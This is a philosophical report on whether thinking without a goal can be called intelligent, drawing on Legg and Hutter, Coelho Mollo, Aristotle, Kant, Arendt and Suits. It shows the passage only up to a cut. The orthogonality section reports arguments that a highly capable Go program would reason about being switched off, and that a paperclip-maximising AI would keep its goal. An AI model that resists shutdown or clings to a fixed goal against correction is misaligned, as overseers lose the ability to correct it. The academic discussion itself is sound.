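# Creativity for Its Own Sake and Goal-Directed Intelligence: Can Cognition Without a Goal Be Called Intelligent?

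## What are goals, intelligence and doing something for its own sake?

Researchers in psychology, philosophy and artificial intelligence often describe intelligence as the ability to reach goals, such as proving a theorem, finding a meal or winning a game of chess. Much human thinking seems to have no such goal, as when people solve puzzles nobody set them, do sums they have no use for, or get ideas while staring out of train windows. This raises two questions: does such thinking really lack a goal, and if it does, should anyone call it intelligent? The same questions arise for AI systems, which engineers mostly build to carry out tasks but can also leave running without a task.

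A goal here is a state or standard that guides a system's behaviour, so that the behaviour would change if the goal, or the way to reach it, changed. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, use a condition of this kind to tell agents from other things. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit has a goal, because it would pick another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock may block a pipe as well as any plug, but it has no goal, because it would sit there just the same if the pipe were wider.

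Their worked example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. Cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and in the left-hand one with probability 0.1. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and otherwise slides the opposite way. Setting off to the right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and setting off to the left with probability 0.3. If the cheese is moved so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse learns this, a mouse that is after cheese starts going left. If instead the cheese stays where it was but the ice gets so bad that three steps in four slide the wrong way, the mouse should again set off to the left, because that is now the best way to end up on the right. A mouse that kept setting off to the right after either change would have a tendency to go right, but its steps would be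 no evidence that it was after cheese.

### One mathematician, four cases

One morning a mathematician proves a limit on how long a certain loading schedule can take, which a shipping company has commissioned her to do. After lunch she plays with numbers. She reverses the digits of 57 and adds the two numbers: 57 + 75 = 132. She does the same with 132 and gets 132 + 231 = 363, which reads the same in both directions. So she tries 58, and then 59, which needs three rounds and ends at 1111. Nobody has asked for this and she has no plans for it. At a restaurant that evening she adds up the bill, as she has done with every bill since she was a student, although a friend has already paid. Walking home, she is thinking about the friend's new job, then a song, then the chance of rain, when she suddenly sees how to shorten the morning's proof.

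The commissioned proof is instrumental because she does it to get something else, a fee. Its goal is easy to find because she would prove something different if the company changed the schedule, and she would try another method if one failed.

She plays with numbers for its own sake, which means that she values the activity itself and not some further result. Philosophers call this kind of value final. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, define it as the value a thing has as an end, and distinguish it from intrinsic value, which depends on a thing's internal properties. She wrote the morning's proof for the fee, and she wants the fee for the rent, so asking "Why?" leads to a series of further reasons. Asking why she reverses digits leads only to the answer that she enjoys it. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, lists entertainment with food, comfort and the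 absence of pain among the desires that normally end this sort of questioning.

But having no further purpose is different from having no goal. While she plays, she is trying to reach a number that reads the same both ways. If she adds the last column wrongly and gets 365, she corrects it once she notices. Something is plainly guiding her calculation, though philosophers of play disagree about whether she really wants to reach a target like this or only uses it to enjoy the play.

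The restaurant bill is a harder case. A habit is a learned response that a situation triggers, whatever the result is worth at the time. She adds up the bill because it has arrived, much as the stubborn mouse goes right, even though the meal is already paid for and the total is worth nothing to her. She acquired the habit by checking bills to avoid overpaying, but that goal does not guide her tonight. Even so, this is only a candidate for behaviour without a goal. If she noticed that she had skipped a line, she would probably go back for it, so a standard of correctness may still govern the adding even when the total doesn't matter to her.

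On the walk her thought is undirected. It moves between the job, the song and the rain, and nothing holds it to any of them. She is walking to get home, but her thinking has no goal that she could name, and at no point could it have gone wrong. The idea concerned the morning's proof, though, so perhaps she was still pursuing the morning's goal without noticing.

Only habit and undirected thought could count as cognition with no present goal. Although often cited, play and art are poor examples of goalless thinking, because a person absorbed in a game is often trying very hard to do something. Real episodes of thinking also mix motives. A mathematician paid for a proof may well enjoy the work, in which case she does it both for the fee and for its own sake.

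### Function, aim and ascribed goal

Some disputes about whether an activity has a goal persist because people mean different things by "goal". One person may mean a function, another an aim, and a third a goal that an observer ascribes.

A capacity's function is the effect for which natural selection favoured it or a designer built it. *Function and Teleology* gives the examples of windscreen wipers, which are on the car because they clear water, and hearts, which exist today because pumping blood helped the ancestors of today's animals. A useful effect can also be accidental, and so not a function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996, revised 2026) gives noses holding up spectacles as the standard case. The entry also covers rival accounts, some of which define a part's function as whatever it contributes to the larger system now, regardless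 of history. The historical sense is the one that matters here, because people invoke it when they claim that play is "really for" something.

An aim is what the agent itself is after, whereas an ascribed goal is one that an observer attributes to a system to explain or predict it. Dennett (1971) introduced the idea of an ascribed goal in *Intentional Systems* with the example of a chess computer. An opponent could in principle predict the computer's next move from the physics of its circuits or from its program, but both methods are hopeless in practice. It works far better to suppose that the computer wants to win and ask what its best move would be. Dennett called this supposition the intentional stance, and held that a thing counts as an intentional system only in relation to someone who is trying to explain or predict it. In a later essay, Dennett extends the strategy to clams and even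 to lightning, which an electrician had described as always wanting the best way to ground.

A thermostat clearly has a goal in only two of the three senses. Its function is to keep the room at the set temperature, since its makers built it for that. An observer can also ascribe a goal to it and predict its behaviour well. But it is doubtful that it has an aim. Kenton and colleagues imagine someone altering the heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat does not adapt and keeps switching the heater on when the room is cold. Its designers would have wired it differently had they known, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. An older tradition has a looser standard. As *Teleological Notions in Biology* recounts, Norbert Wiener and two colleagues argued in 1943 that goal-directed behaviour, in animals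 and machines alike, is simply behaviour controlled by feedback, which a thermostat has. On the definition of a goal given above, the thermostat is a borderline case, because its behaviour changes when someone turns the dial but not when someone reverses the heater.

The distinction between function and aim matters most for the number play. Liquin and Lombrozo, in *Explanation-Seeking Curiosity in Childhood*, treat children's desire for explanations as a drive they feel. It involves intrinsic motivation, which is interest in an activity itself rather than in payment or praise, and it leads children to learn about causes they cannot see. *The Development of Children's Causal Explanations* raises the possibility that a drive to explain evolved because it generally helps learning. If that is right, and if the mathematician's delight in 363 comes from the same drive, then her pleasure has an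 evolutionary function, which is roughly that it led her ancestors to find out how things work, and this benefited them. But she is not trying to understand her surroundings better or to leave more descendants, and if someone convinced her that reversing digits would never help with either, she would still go on to 60.

The evolutionary story could easily be wrong about this case. Reversing digits reveals no hidden causes, and the pleasure might be a by-product of a drive that selection favoured for other reasons, much as noses hold up spectacles but did not evolve to do so. But the argument depends only on the point that a function, where there is one, may differ from what the agent is after. So we cannot show that play is instrumental, in the sense that the commissioned proof is, just by pointing to its evolutionary benefits.

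It can also be too easy to ascribe goals to a system. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) turns Dennett's idea into a formal measure. Roughly, a system is directed at a goal to the extent that an observer can predict its choices by assuming it pursues that goal as well as possible. In a maze with cheese, a mouse that wanders at random scores lowest, and one that always takes the uniquely best step scores highest. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object that the result depends on how the observer sets up the model. If the maze has no cheese, a mouse searching for cheese looks the same as one strolling about. Even if there is cheese, an observer may be unable to tell whether the mouse wants that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. They conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively.

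That seems too strong as a general verdict. One can put the cheese back and see whether the mouse changes course, the kind of experiment Kenton and colleagues recommend. The worry about which goal to name is harder to answer. The mathematician may be after a number that reads the same in both directions, any pretty pattern, or a pleasant afternoon, and her pencil marks fit all of these. The restaurant case raises a different problem, because a diner at the next table would naturally assume that she wants to check the total. The diner could correctly predict every stroke of her pen on that basis and still be wrong about why she is adding.

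### Intelligence, and having a capacity without using it

Cognition is a broader notion than intelligence. It covers any processing of information by a mind or machine, so all four of the mathematician's episodes qualify. Coelho Mollo (2022), in *Intelligent Behaviour*, argues for keeping it broad, because cognitive scientists study perception, memory, automatic routines and habits as well as reasoning and planning. On Coelho Mollo's account, an intelligent system is one whose behaviour is, "often enough", general (appropriate in many different circumstances), flexible (able to change when circumstances do), goal-directed, and adaptive (shaped by past dealings with the world). Most definitions of intelligence mention at least one of these features, goals among them.

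Coelho Mollo leaves the words "often enough" vague on purpose. They exclude a single lucky success, and they make intelligence a property of the system over time. The account does not require each piece of behaviour to have all four features, so an intelligent person who adds up a pointless bill is still intelligent. The demand for generality excludes a system that does only one thing well, such as recognising objects in pictures.

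Having a capacity is different from exercising it. A mathematician who is asleep can still prove theorems in the sense that she hasn't lost the ability. Coelho Mollo considers the more drastic case of people whose permanent paralysis prevents any behaviour at all. To call them intelligent, an observer has to rely on something besides their behaviour, such as grounds for thinking that they still have dispositions to behave intelligently but cannot show them. Researchers who test AI systems face a milder version of the problem, because a system may fail at a task for lack of ability or for lack of what we would call effort in a person. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a method, due to Tom Everitt and colleagues, that first estimates what the system can do in controlled conditions and then assesses how far it uses those capabilities on the task.

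"Intelligent" can describe the mathematician, her skill at arithmetic, or the particular sum she did over the empty plates. She acquired the skill by working towards goals, and she can use it flexibly when she needs to. That doesn't settle whether tonight's sum was intelligent. An argument that moves from the person to the act has to explain why the word applies to both, which is the hard part.

### Some terms from AI

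In reinforcement learning, a system acts, a person or a program gives the outcome a number called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the system so that highly rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. For a system that writes proofs, the reward might depend on whether a checker accepts the proof. Reward is closer to function than to aim, because it records what the training favoured, and the trained system may end up pursuing something else that happened to earn high scores. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, list one failure of this sort as goal misgeneralisation, in which the system learns a goal that fits its training data and then applies it wrongly in new situations.

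A language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to estimate which token (a word or piece of a word) is likely to come next. To produce an answer, it takes in the text so far, picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats until it produces a marker that ends its turn. Developers usually train the model further, often by reinforcement learning, to make its answers more useful.

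A language model agent is a language model inside a loop that lets it act. *Memorix* (2026) describes a loop in which the model can output a request to a tool, such as a web search. The software adds the result to the text, and the model continues. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) also includes planning, checking outcomes and a memory that the system updates as it runs. The user normally supplies the goal in ordinary language, but the loop can run on any starting text, including one that contains no task.

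### Two questions in one

"Can cognition without a goal be called intelligent?" combines two questions, whether an intelligent being must have goals and whether each intelligent act or thought must serve one. If every intelligent act serves a goal, then whatever acts intelligently has goals, at least while it does so. The reverse does not follow, since a person might hold that nothing can be intelligent without goals and still count the idea on the walk as an intelligent thought that served none of them.

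The example of the mathematician applies only to the question about acts and thoughts. Her habits and her wandering mind belong to someone who also has goals, such as earning fees and proving theorems, so they cannot show what intelligence would be like in a being that never had a goal. A machine might be such a being, though an ordinary human is not.

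## Why do so many definitions of intelligence mention goals?

No definition of intelligence is accepted by everyone. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, list 71, and only 11 of them use the word "goal": nine of the 18 by AI researchers, two of the 35 by psychologists, and none of the 18 from dictionaries, encyclopaedias and groups of experts. A few more psychologists use a near equivalent, such as David Wechsler, who mentions acting "purposefully". Most of the other definitions refer to learning, reasoning, understanding or adapting to new situations.

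Legg and Hutter think that definitions of intelligence imply goals even when they don't mention them. Many describe someone who succeeds or profits in dealing with the world, and success implies an objective. Many also stress learning and adaptation, which would be pointless if the person already knew everything that was going to happen. Legg and Hutter base their own definition on these two features: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Under this definition, abilities like reasoning and planning matter because they help an agent achieve goals. Knowledge counts only if the agent can use it, since otherwise a library might qualify as intelligent.

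Some definitions in the collection are harder to treat this way. R. W. Young defined intelligence as the faculty by which a mind perceives order in what had seemed disordered. That fits the mathematician who noticed that 132 + 231 reads the same in both directions, whether or not her discovery is useful. Legg and Hutter could reply that people who are good at seeing order tend to do better at whatever they attempt. That is probably true, but it makes success a result of intelligence, which is a weaker claim than that intelligence is the ability to succeed.

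### The formula

The same two authors also turned their definition into mathematics. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, give the intelligence of an agent as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ in a very large set, E. The symbols mean the following:

- π is the agent, which they treat as a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives a probability for each possible next action.
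- μ is an environment, a rule that answers each action with an observation and a reward.
- E contains every environment that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
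- Υ, the Greek capital upsilon, is the agent's final score.

The term 2^(−K(μ)) is a weight that halves with every extra bit of complexity, so simpler environments count for more. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and continues with 58. The weighting favours agents that would predict 10.

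Suppose there were only two environments, with K = 3 and K = 5. Their weights are 2^(−3) = 1/8 and 2^(−5) = 1/32. A generalist does well in the simple environment and moderately in the complex one, while a specialist has mastered the complex one but does poorly in the simple one.

| Agent | Expected reward, K = 3 | Expected reward, K = 5 | Weighted sum | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8/8 + 0.4/32 | 0.1125 |
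| Specialist | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2/8 + 1.0/32 | 0.05625 |

Both agents collect 1.2 in total before weighting, but the generalist ends up with twice the score because a point in the simple environment counts four times as much. Legg and Hutter similarly conclude that a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have worked would outscore Deep Blue, IBM's top-level chess computer, because the table is of some use in almost every environment, while Deep Blue only plays chess.

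Nobody can calculate an agent's exact score this way, because the sum has infinitely many terms and no program can work out K for every environment. Legg and Hutter accept this and offer the formula as a definition that practical tests could approximate.

### What the goal is doing there

The formula has no symbol for a goal. The goal is implicit in the environment, which determines what earns a reward. Legg and Hutter wanted to set tasks for agents that might not understand language, so they borrowed the animal trainer's method of rewarding the right behaviour. Every agent then has the same goal in the narrow sense of getting more reward, but in a broader sense the goal varies with the environment. One environment may reward winning at chess and another losing, so the same moves would score well in the first and badly in the second. The formula includes goals to supply a standard for scoring.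 Without any rewards, V would be undefined and there would be nothing to add up.

This has an odd consequence for curiosity, which counts only when it brings in reward. Legg and Hutter describe an intricate environment that always pays the maximum reward, whatever the agent does. An agent that worked out all the environment's hidden relationships would score no higher than one that did nothing. The same ability would raise its score in other environments, but only by earning it more reward. In another of their illustrations, one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per turn, while a second explores for 80 turns at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 per turn. The explorer trails by 36 to 90 after 100 turns but leads by 936 to 900 after 1,000, and on this measure its exploration is valuable only because of that later gain.

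Legg and Hutter also don't let the agent control its own reward. An agent that did could always give itself the maximum, and its score would be meaningless. This doesn't rule out people who set their own targets, because a person can choose a target and still miss it. The mathematician chose to look for numbers that read the same both ways, and she could have chosen something else, but she can't make 365 one of them.

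They do consider an agent with no objective at all. They write that such an agent might be intelligent "in an abstract sense", but that its intelligence would be unobservable and of no practical consequence. This gives engineers a reason to ignore such an agent, but it doesn't show that one is impossible.

### The child who does not care about the test

A school might give a nine-year-old girl Raven's progressive matrices, a reasoning test that uses patterns of shapes. One item might show a circle in a box, then a circle with a cross in it, then a circle with a triangle in it, and she has to pick the shape that comes next. She could get nearly all the items right even if she had no interest in the result and nobody had promised her a reward.

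The school wants to know how well this child reasons, and the people who wrote the test decided which answers are correct. But it would be strange to make her intelligence depend on whether she shares their goals. Cyril Burt, one of the psychologists in Legg and Hutter's collection, wrote that in measuring intelligence "we try to rule out the effects of the child's zeal, interest, industry". For Burt, caring about the test distorts the measurement. If a child cared so little that she left every page blank, she would get no marks, and a sensible tester would conclude only that the test had failed to measure her.

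Although the student doesn't care about her score, she must be trying to pick the right shape, or she would tick boxes at random. If the teacher told her to pick the odd one out instead, her ticks would change, so by the definition used here she has a goal, even if it came from the teacher and she holds it weakly.

A small change to the story removes the goal. Suppose the booklet is lying open before the test begins, and she glances at it and sees how the pattern continues, much as people read a road sign without deciding to. Nobody has set her a question and she isn't looking for anything. She still sees the pattern correctly, presumably using the same ability that gets her the marks ten minutes later. A function is different from an aim, so she can lack a goal even if finding patterns is the function of some part of her brain.

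We can't tell from this measure whether that glance was intelligent. Doctors measure a patient's lungs by having her blow into a tube as hard as she can. The doctor gets a reading only if she pursues that goal, but it doesn't follow that all her other breaths have goals. Similarly, a tester may need goals to bring out an ability that also operates without them. So the fact that we measure intelligence by goals doesn't show that every exercise of intelligence serves a goal, though that might still be true for some other reason.

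Legg and Hutter come closest to such a reason when they judge a single choice. A stranger lays twenty $10 notes on a table and, pointing to each in turn, asks, "Yes or no?" The player gets the note if she says yes, and he keeps it if she says no. By the thirteenth note, any intelligent player will be saying yes every time. Unknown to her, he will shoot her if she says yes to the thirteenth. Legg and Hutter hold that yes is still the intelligent answer because, given what she knew, it was the most likely to succeed. They explain the act's intelligence by its relation to a goal, even though the act fails to achieve that goal. But the player already wants the money and is choosing between options, so the example doesn't help us judge the child's glance, which involved no choice.

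### How often is "often enough"?

Coelho Mollo starts from the same collection of definitions and arrives at the account described earlier, in which an intelligent system's behaviour is general, flexible, goal-directed and adaptive often enough. He offers this as a working description for scientists who study people, animals and machines, rather than a strict definition, and sets five requirements that any such description should meet.

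First, a description of intelligence should not favour one species. If humans are the model, then playing chess or doing logic becomes the mark of intelligence, and researchers may overlook an animal that is clever in some other way. Second, it should not favour evolved systems over built ones, and third, it should not favour one kind of internal mechanism over another. That leaves behaviour as the natural thing to look at. Fourth, "intelligence" should mean something that "cognition" and "rationality" don't already cover. Coelho Mollo therefore prefers a threshold, however blurred, to the view that bacteria and plants are all slightly intelligent, which adds little to saying that they have cognition. Finally, the description should be guided by how scientists already use the word, though it may tidy up that usage.

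This last requirement brings in goal-directedness. Coelho Mollo includes it because researchers keep mentioning it, explicitly or implicitly, and he doesn't argue separately that intelligence is impossible without it. So his account is good evidence of what scientists mean by "intelligence", but much weaker evidence about whether they would be wrong to apply the word more widely.

"Often enough" allows for much behaviour that serves no goal, such as adding up bills that a friend has paid. Coelho Mollo sets no fixed limit on how much. He would decide case by case, according to whether calling the system intelligent helps to explain what it does. Because he applies "intelligent" to systems, his account leaves open whether the adding is itself intelligent. The account also covers only observable behaviour, so when the mathematician sees how to shorten her proof on the walk home, there is nothing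 to assess until she writes it down.

The account would still depend on goals if "goal-directed" were deleted from the list. General behaviour is appropriate in many circumstances, and flexible behaviour changes appropriately when circumstances do. Coelho Mollo judges what is appropriate by the system's needs and goals. Needs are a looser standard than goals, since a plant needs water but doesn't aim at anything in the sense that a person does. One could also propose truth or validity as the standard. A proof is valid or invalid whatever its author wanted, and the child was right about the pattern although she wasn't trying to be. A definition based on standards like these could count her glance as intelligent. It would still need some standard, because otherwise there would be no difference between seeing the pattern and imagining one.

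### Thinking for pleasure and painting without a plan

In *Intelligence Reconsidered*, the essayist Venkatesh Rao (2017) starts from the enjoyment of thinking and defines intelligence as "the ability to think interesting thoughts". Rao retells a story about a record-breaking sprinter who joked that he ran fast because running hurts and he liked to get it over with. The joke works because we assume that great runners enjoy running. Rao complains that most definitions of intelligence treat thinking the way the sprinter jokingly treated running, as an effort that any sensible creature stops once it has what it wants. An extreme example, taken from Dennett, is a sea creature that uses its brain to find a rock to settle on and then eats the brain. People, by contrast, go on thinking when nothing requires it. Rao calls such thinking autotelic, meaning done for its own sake, and credits Hannah Arendt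 with an earlier version of the contrast.

Rao explains "interesting" as whatever is enjoyable to think about, and admits that this makes it a tautology to say that interesting things are enjoyable to think about. The definition of intelligence is not strictly circular, because Rao never uses "intelligence" to explain "interesting" or "enjoyable". But it now rests only on enjoyment, which is not an ability. An amateur who enjoys trying to square the circle with ruler and compasses, which mathematicians have known to be impossible since 1882, would be more intelligent than a bored accountant who finds every error in the books. Rao's own remarks support this objection, since they acknowledge that people can enjoy thinking without being very good at it and that many who are very good at it don't enjoy it.

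The definition works better if "interesting" is a matter of judgement. It takes some skill to see that reversing the digits of 59 is worth another try and that reversing 11 is not. But then a thought can be uninteresting however much the thinker enjoys it, and the definition again relies on a standard other than pleasure. Rao is more persuasive about why people think as much as they do. Someone who enjoys thinking carries on after solving the problem, and may well get more thinking done than a more gifted person who finds it a chore. People who define intelligence by goals can accept this point about motive.

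Boddington (2025), in *Artificial intelligence, the limits of human cognition, and the poverty of ‘rationality’*, draws on research into dementia care to object to goal-based definitions. She criticizes the definition given by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who holds that people are intelligent to the extent that we can expect their actions to achieve their objectives. She is not surprised that such definitions come from people who work on technology, since technology exists to get things done. The lopsided count in Legg and Hutter's collection fits that explanation.

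Some of Boddington's evidence comes from researchers who observed hospital wards for weeks or months. They saw patients with dementia get out of bed to go to the toilet or stretch their legs, and found that others on the ward mistook this for aimless "wandering". These patients had goals that other people had missed, so Russell could call their behaviour intelligent. He would have more trouble with Boddington's next question, which is why wandering for no particular reason shouldn't also count as a form of rational agency on a ward where there is almost nothing else to do.

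She also describes workshops in which an artist painted alongside people with dementia and watched how they worked. Participants adjusted the tip of the brush and the thickness of the paint to make different marks, and some said their ideas came as they put the paint on. One said, "I might as well slosh it on", and found it very satisfying. Boddington concludes that intelligence need not involve a plan directed efficiently at a goal.

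These are close observations of a few people, not a controlled experiment, but they are some evidence against the need for a plan. They are weaker evidence against the need for a goal. Someone who thins the paint to get a fainter mark is guiding the brush towards that mark, even if she hadn't thought of it ten seconds earlier, and Boddington calls the painting "purposeful". Her picture of people idly whittling bits of wood round a campfire to see how they turn out is a better example of acting without a goal. Boddington values such moments for their own sake, and worries that admiring efficiency above all makes it easier to look down on people whose minds are failing. She may be right on both counts, but the value of an activity doesn't show that it is intelligent, since sleep is valuable too.

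### Does intelligence require motivation?

Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, take the opposite view from Rao and Boddington. They mainly argue that an intelligent system doesn't need a body, but they also define intelligence as having four properties: motivation, the ability to predict, an understanding of cause and effect, and learning from experience. Motivation sets goals and measures progress towards them. They argue that a system that only predicts has learned which symbols tend to go together, but nothing in those patterns makes one state of affairs better than another. Without such a ranking, the system would have no reason to do one thing rather than another.

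This is plausible as an account of action, but the case for including motivation in the definition of intelligence is weaker. Ma and Narayanan take five well-known definitions, including Legg and Hutter's, and argue that a system with all four properties would satisfy every one of them. That would show that the four properties together are enough, but not that a system needs each of them. Ma and Narayanan add that prediction alone would satisfy none of the definitions. If so, an intelligent system needs something besides prediction, but that might be an understanding of causes rather than motivation.

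Motivation is necessary under some of the five definitions because they mention goals or purposes. The case is less clear for a definition that doesn't, such as a statement signed by 52 experts that lists reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly and learning. Ma and Narayanan find motivation in this statement by asserting that planning and problem solving are goal-directed uses of reasoning. That may be true, but the child who glanced at the booklet seems to have done a little abstract thinking without a goal.

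They also require only a minimal kind of motivation. They regard feelings, consciousness and the ability to invent new goals as features of human intelligence specifically, and allow that an "uncaring" algorithm that only follows instructions could be intelligent if it achieved its goals effectively. The child taking the test has at least this much motivation, since she picks the right shape over the wrong ones even though she doesn't care about any of them. Even if every intelligent being must have some motivation, it doesn't follow that motivation is involved each time the being thinks.

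### Intelligence that questions its goals

All the goal-based definitions so far take the goal as given and treat intelligence as the ability to pursue it. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, call this instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given end. They contrast it with general intelligence of the human kind, which includes the ability to examine the end. They draw this distinction while criticising an argument about the dangers of AI that has the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" as a premise. The thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. Müller and Cannon think the thesis is true of instrumental intelligence but doubtful for general intelligence.

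Müller and Cannon's best example is an adult playing chess with a young child. A chess program looks for the strongest move, but the adult can remember that the point is for both of them to enjoy the game and let the child win, or can stop playing because something more important has come up. Müller and Cannon call this moving between frames, where a frame determines what counts as relevant to the problem. A foot soldier mostly works inside one frame, looking for good ways to carry out an order. A general has to keep asking what the problem is, and may decide to lose a battle to win the war.

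Müller and Cannon then imagine a program vastly better than today's at the board game Go. People who worry about such systems expect it to work out that it cannot win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon ask why a program that can reason about things outside the game would never think that some of them matter more than winning at Go.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, argues that an AI could consider whether another goal would be better than its own, but would have no reason to conclude that it was. To judge whether one goal is better than another, an agent needs a criterion, and until it has changed its goal, the only criterion it has is the goal it started with. Häggström gives the example of an AI that aims to make as many paperclips as possible. If it wonders whether to devote itself to preserving ecosystems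 instead, it will ask which choice leads to more paperclips, and will nearly always keep its goal. It would switch if a more powerful AI promised to maintain a mountain of 10^17 paperclips in return, but only for the sake of those paperclips. Häggström therefore sees no need for a second kind of intelligence, and would be "hard-pressed to suggest" any aspect of intelligence that doesn't serve some goal.

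Someone once asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't see that ecosystems are worth more than paperclips. He answered that a machine that changed course for this reason would never have had paperclips as its final goal. Its goal must have been something like "make paperclips until you find something worthier". But if we explain every abandoned goal by a deeper one, no behaviour could count as a counterexample, and it means little that Häggström can't think of any. An observer would need separate evidence of the deeper goal, for instance that the machine had judged other projects by the same measure of worth.

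Häggström allows one exception. If there are objective moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover and would then be compelled to act on, such an agent could drop a goal because the goal was wrong. He doubts that such truths exist, but concedes that his defence of stable final goals partly assumes they don't.

The two sides disagree less about goalless thinking than they seem to. The adult who lets the child win has swapped one goal for another, and the general who gives up a battle still wants to win the war. Müller and Cannon have shown that intelligence can include choosing which goals to pursue, which is different from having no goal.

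A harder case comes from Häggström's remark about people who try one way of life after another until something suits them. He attributes this to confusion about their final goals, not to greater intelligence, but he also grants in passing that people may not have final goals at all. A student choosing between medicine and music, for example, may have no overriding ambition that would settle the choice. She can't ask which career better serves her final goal, but she can still think about the choice well or badly. She might realise that she has only considered medicine to please her father, or she might forget that she faints at the sight of blood. While she thinks, she does have the aim of making up her mind, but tossing a coin would achieve that just as well.

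## Does activity done for its own sake have a goal?

The student choosing between medicine and music is at least trying to make up her mind, and her deliberation ends when she does. Someone who plays a record because she loves the music is not trying to finish it, and it is harder to say what, if anything, she is aiming at.

In *Metaphysics*, Aristotle uses verb tenses to distinguish activities that aim at an end outside themselves from activities that contain their own end. A man who is building a house has not yet built it, and a man who is learning something has not yet learnt it. But anyone who is seeing a thing has already seen it, and the same is true of understanding and living well. Aristotle calls activities of the first kind, such as building, learning and slimming, "movements". They are incomplete until they reach their end, and they have to stop at some point. He calls activities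 of the second kind, such as seeing, thinking and living well, "actualities". Their end is present throughout, and they do not have to stop.

Burnyeat (2022), in *Kinēsis vs. energeia*, regards this passage as out of place in the *Metaphysics*. But the contrast does not depend on the passage, because Aristotle draws much the same one in Book 10 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. Fitting stones together and fluting columns produce only parts of a temple, and the work is incomplete until the whole temple stands, whereas seeing is complete at any moment. In the same book, Aristotle praises contemplation because it produces nothing beyond itself. He seems to mean thinking about what one already knows, since he expects people who have knowledge to spend their time more pleasantly than people who are still looking for it. A mathematician looking for a shorter proof is therefore not contemplating, but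 she may be when she goes back over a finished proof to enjoy how it fits together.

Aristotle says contemplation aims at no end beyond itself, which is different from having no end. Near the start of the *Nicomachean Ethics* he allows that the end of an action can be the activity itself. He also thinks seeing can go better or worse, and goes best when good eyes look at a fine object. A passenger enjoying the view from a train will wipe the window if it mists up. By the definition used here, she has the goal of seeing the view, even though she isn't looking in order to do anything else and her looking has no point of completion.

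The result of the test of tenses also depends on how one describes the activity. Aristotle lists walking as a movement, because someone walking from one place to another has not yet arrived. But someone out for a stroll has already strolled. The mathematician's number play fits both descriptions. She is looking for a number that reads the same forwards and backwards and hasn't found it, so her search is incomplete. But she is also playing with numbers, and has already played with them.

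### Kant on beauty and Arendt on thought

Immanuel Kant found something similar in the pleasure we take in beauty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Aesthetics and Teleology*, he held that this pleasure is disinterested, meaning it neither depends on a desire for the object nor creates one. He writes that it also sustains itself, keeping our mental powers engaged "without ulterior aim" so that we linger over beautiful things.

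Kant's best-known phrase here, "purposiveness without purpose", describes how the object looks. Jeff Searle (2017), who has blogged about Kant, gives the example of a self-portrait in a junk shop. A customer may not know what the picture is or why anyone painted it, but she can see in it the kind of order that purposes produce. She may still have a goal as she looks. If another customer steps in front of her, she will probably lean to one side to keep looking.

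Arendt, in *The Human Condition*, makes a stronger claim about thinking. She uses "cognition" more narrowly than this report does, to mean the processes by which people acquire knowledge. Cognition always has a definite aim and ends when it achieves that aim. If it produces no result, it has failed, just as a carpenter fails if he makes a two-legged table. Thought, by contrast, has no end or aim outside itself and produces no results. Even a poem is not strictly a result of thinking, because the poet has to stop thinking to write it. She reserves the word "intelligence" for the power of logical reasoning, which tests can measure and which computers exercise faster than people do. So she wouldn't call pure thought intelligent, though she doesn't mean this as a criticism of thought.

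Arendt's category of thought is smaller than it seems. She says that cognition's aim can come from "idle curiosity" as well as from practical needs, so the mathematician's number play counts as cognition even if it is useless. A better example of thought would be someone who thinks about justice for years without expecting to settle what it is. Even this person will drop a line of thought when they notice that it contradicts another, so their thinking is held to a standard although they aren't aiming at a result. Arendt's phrase "outside itself" allows for such a standard, as does Aristotle's "beyond itself".

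### How a game is put together

Games help show how an activity can have many goals and still serve no further purpose. *The Elements of Sport* (Suits, 1973) divides game-playing into a goal, the permitted means, the rules and the player's attitude.

In a footrace, the goal is to cross the finish line before the others. Suits calls this the pre-lusory goal, from the Latin *ludus* (game), because one can describe it without mentioning the game. A runner could achieve it by cutting across the infield, but she would not win, because winning also requires using only permitted means.

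A game's rules determine which means are permitted and always exclude the most efficient ones. The designer must exclude enough for the game to work, but not so much that it becomes impossible to play. Suits's example of an impossible game is a race in which the runners must stay on the track but the finish line is off it.

Outside games, people usually avoid an efficient method because it would do some other harm. Runners in a race could safely cut across the infield, but they keep off it only because a rule forbids it. They accept the rule, and the longer route it imposes, so that there can be a race. Suits calls this acceptance the lusory attitude, and he sums up game-playing as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles".

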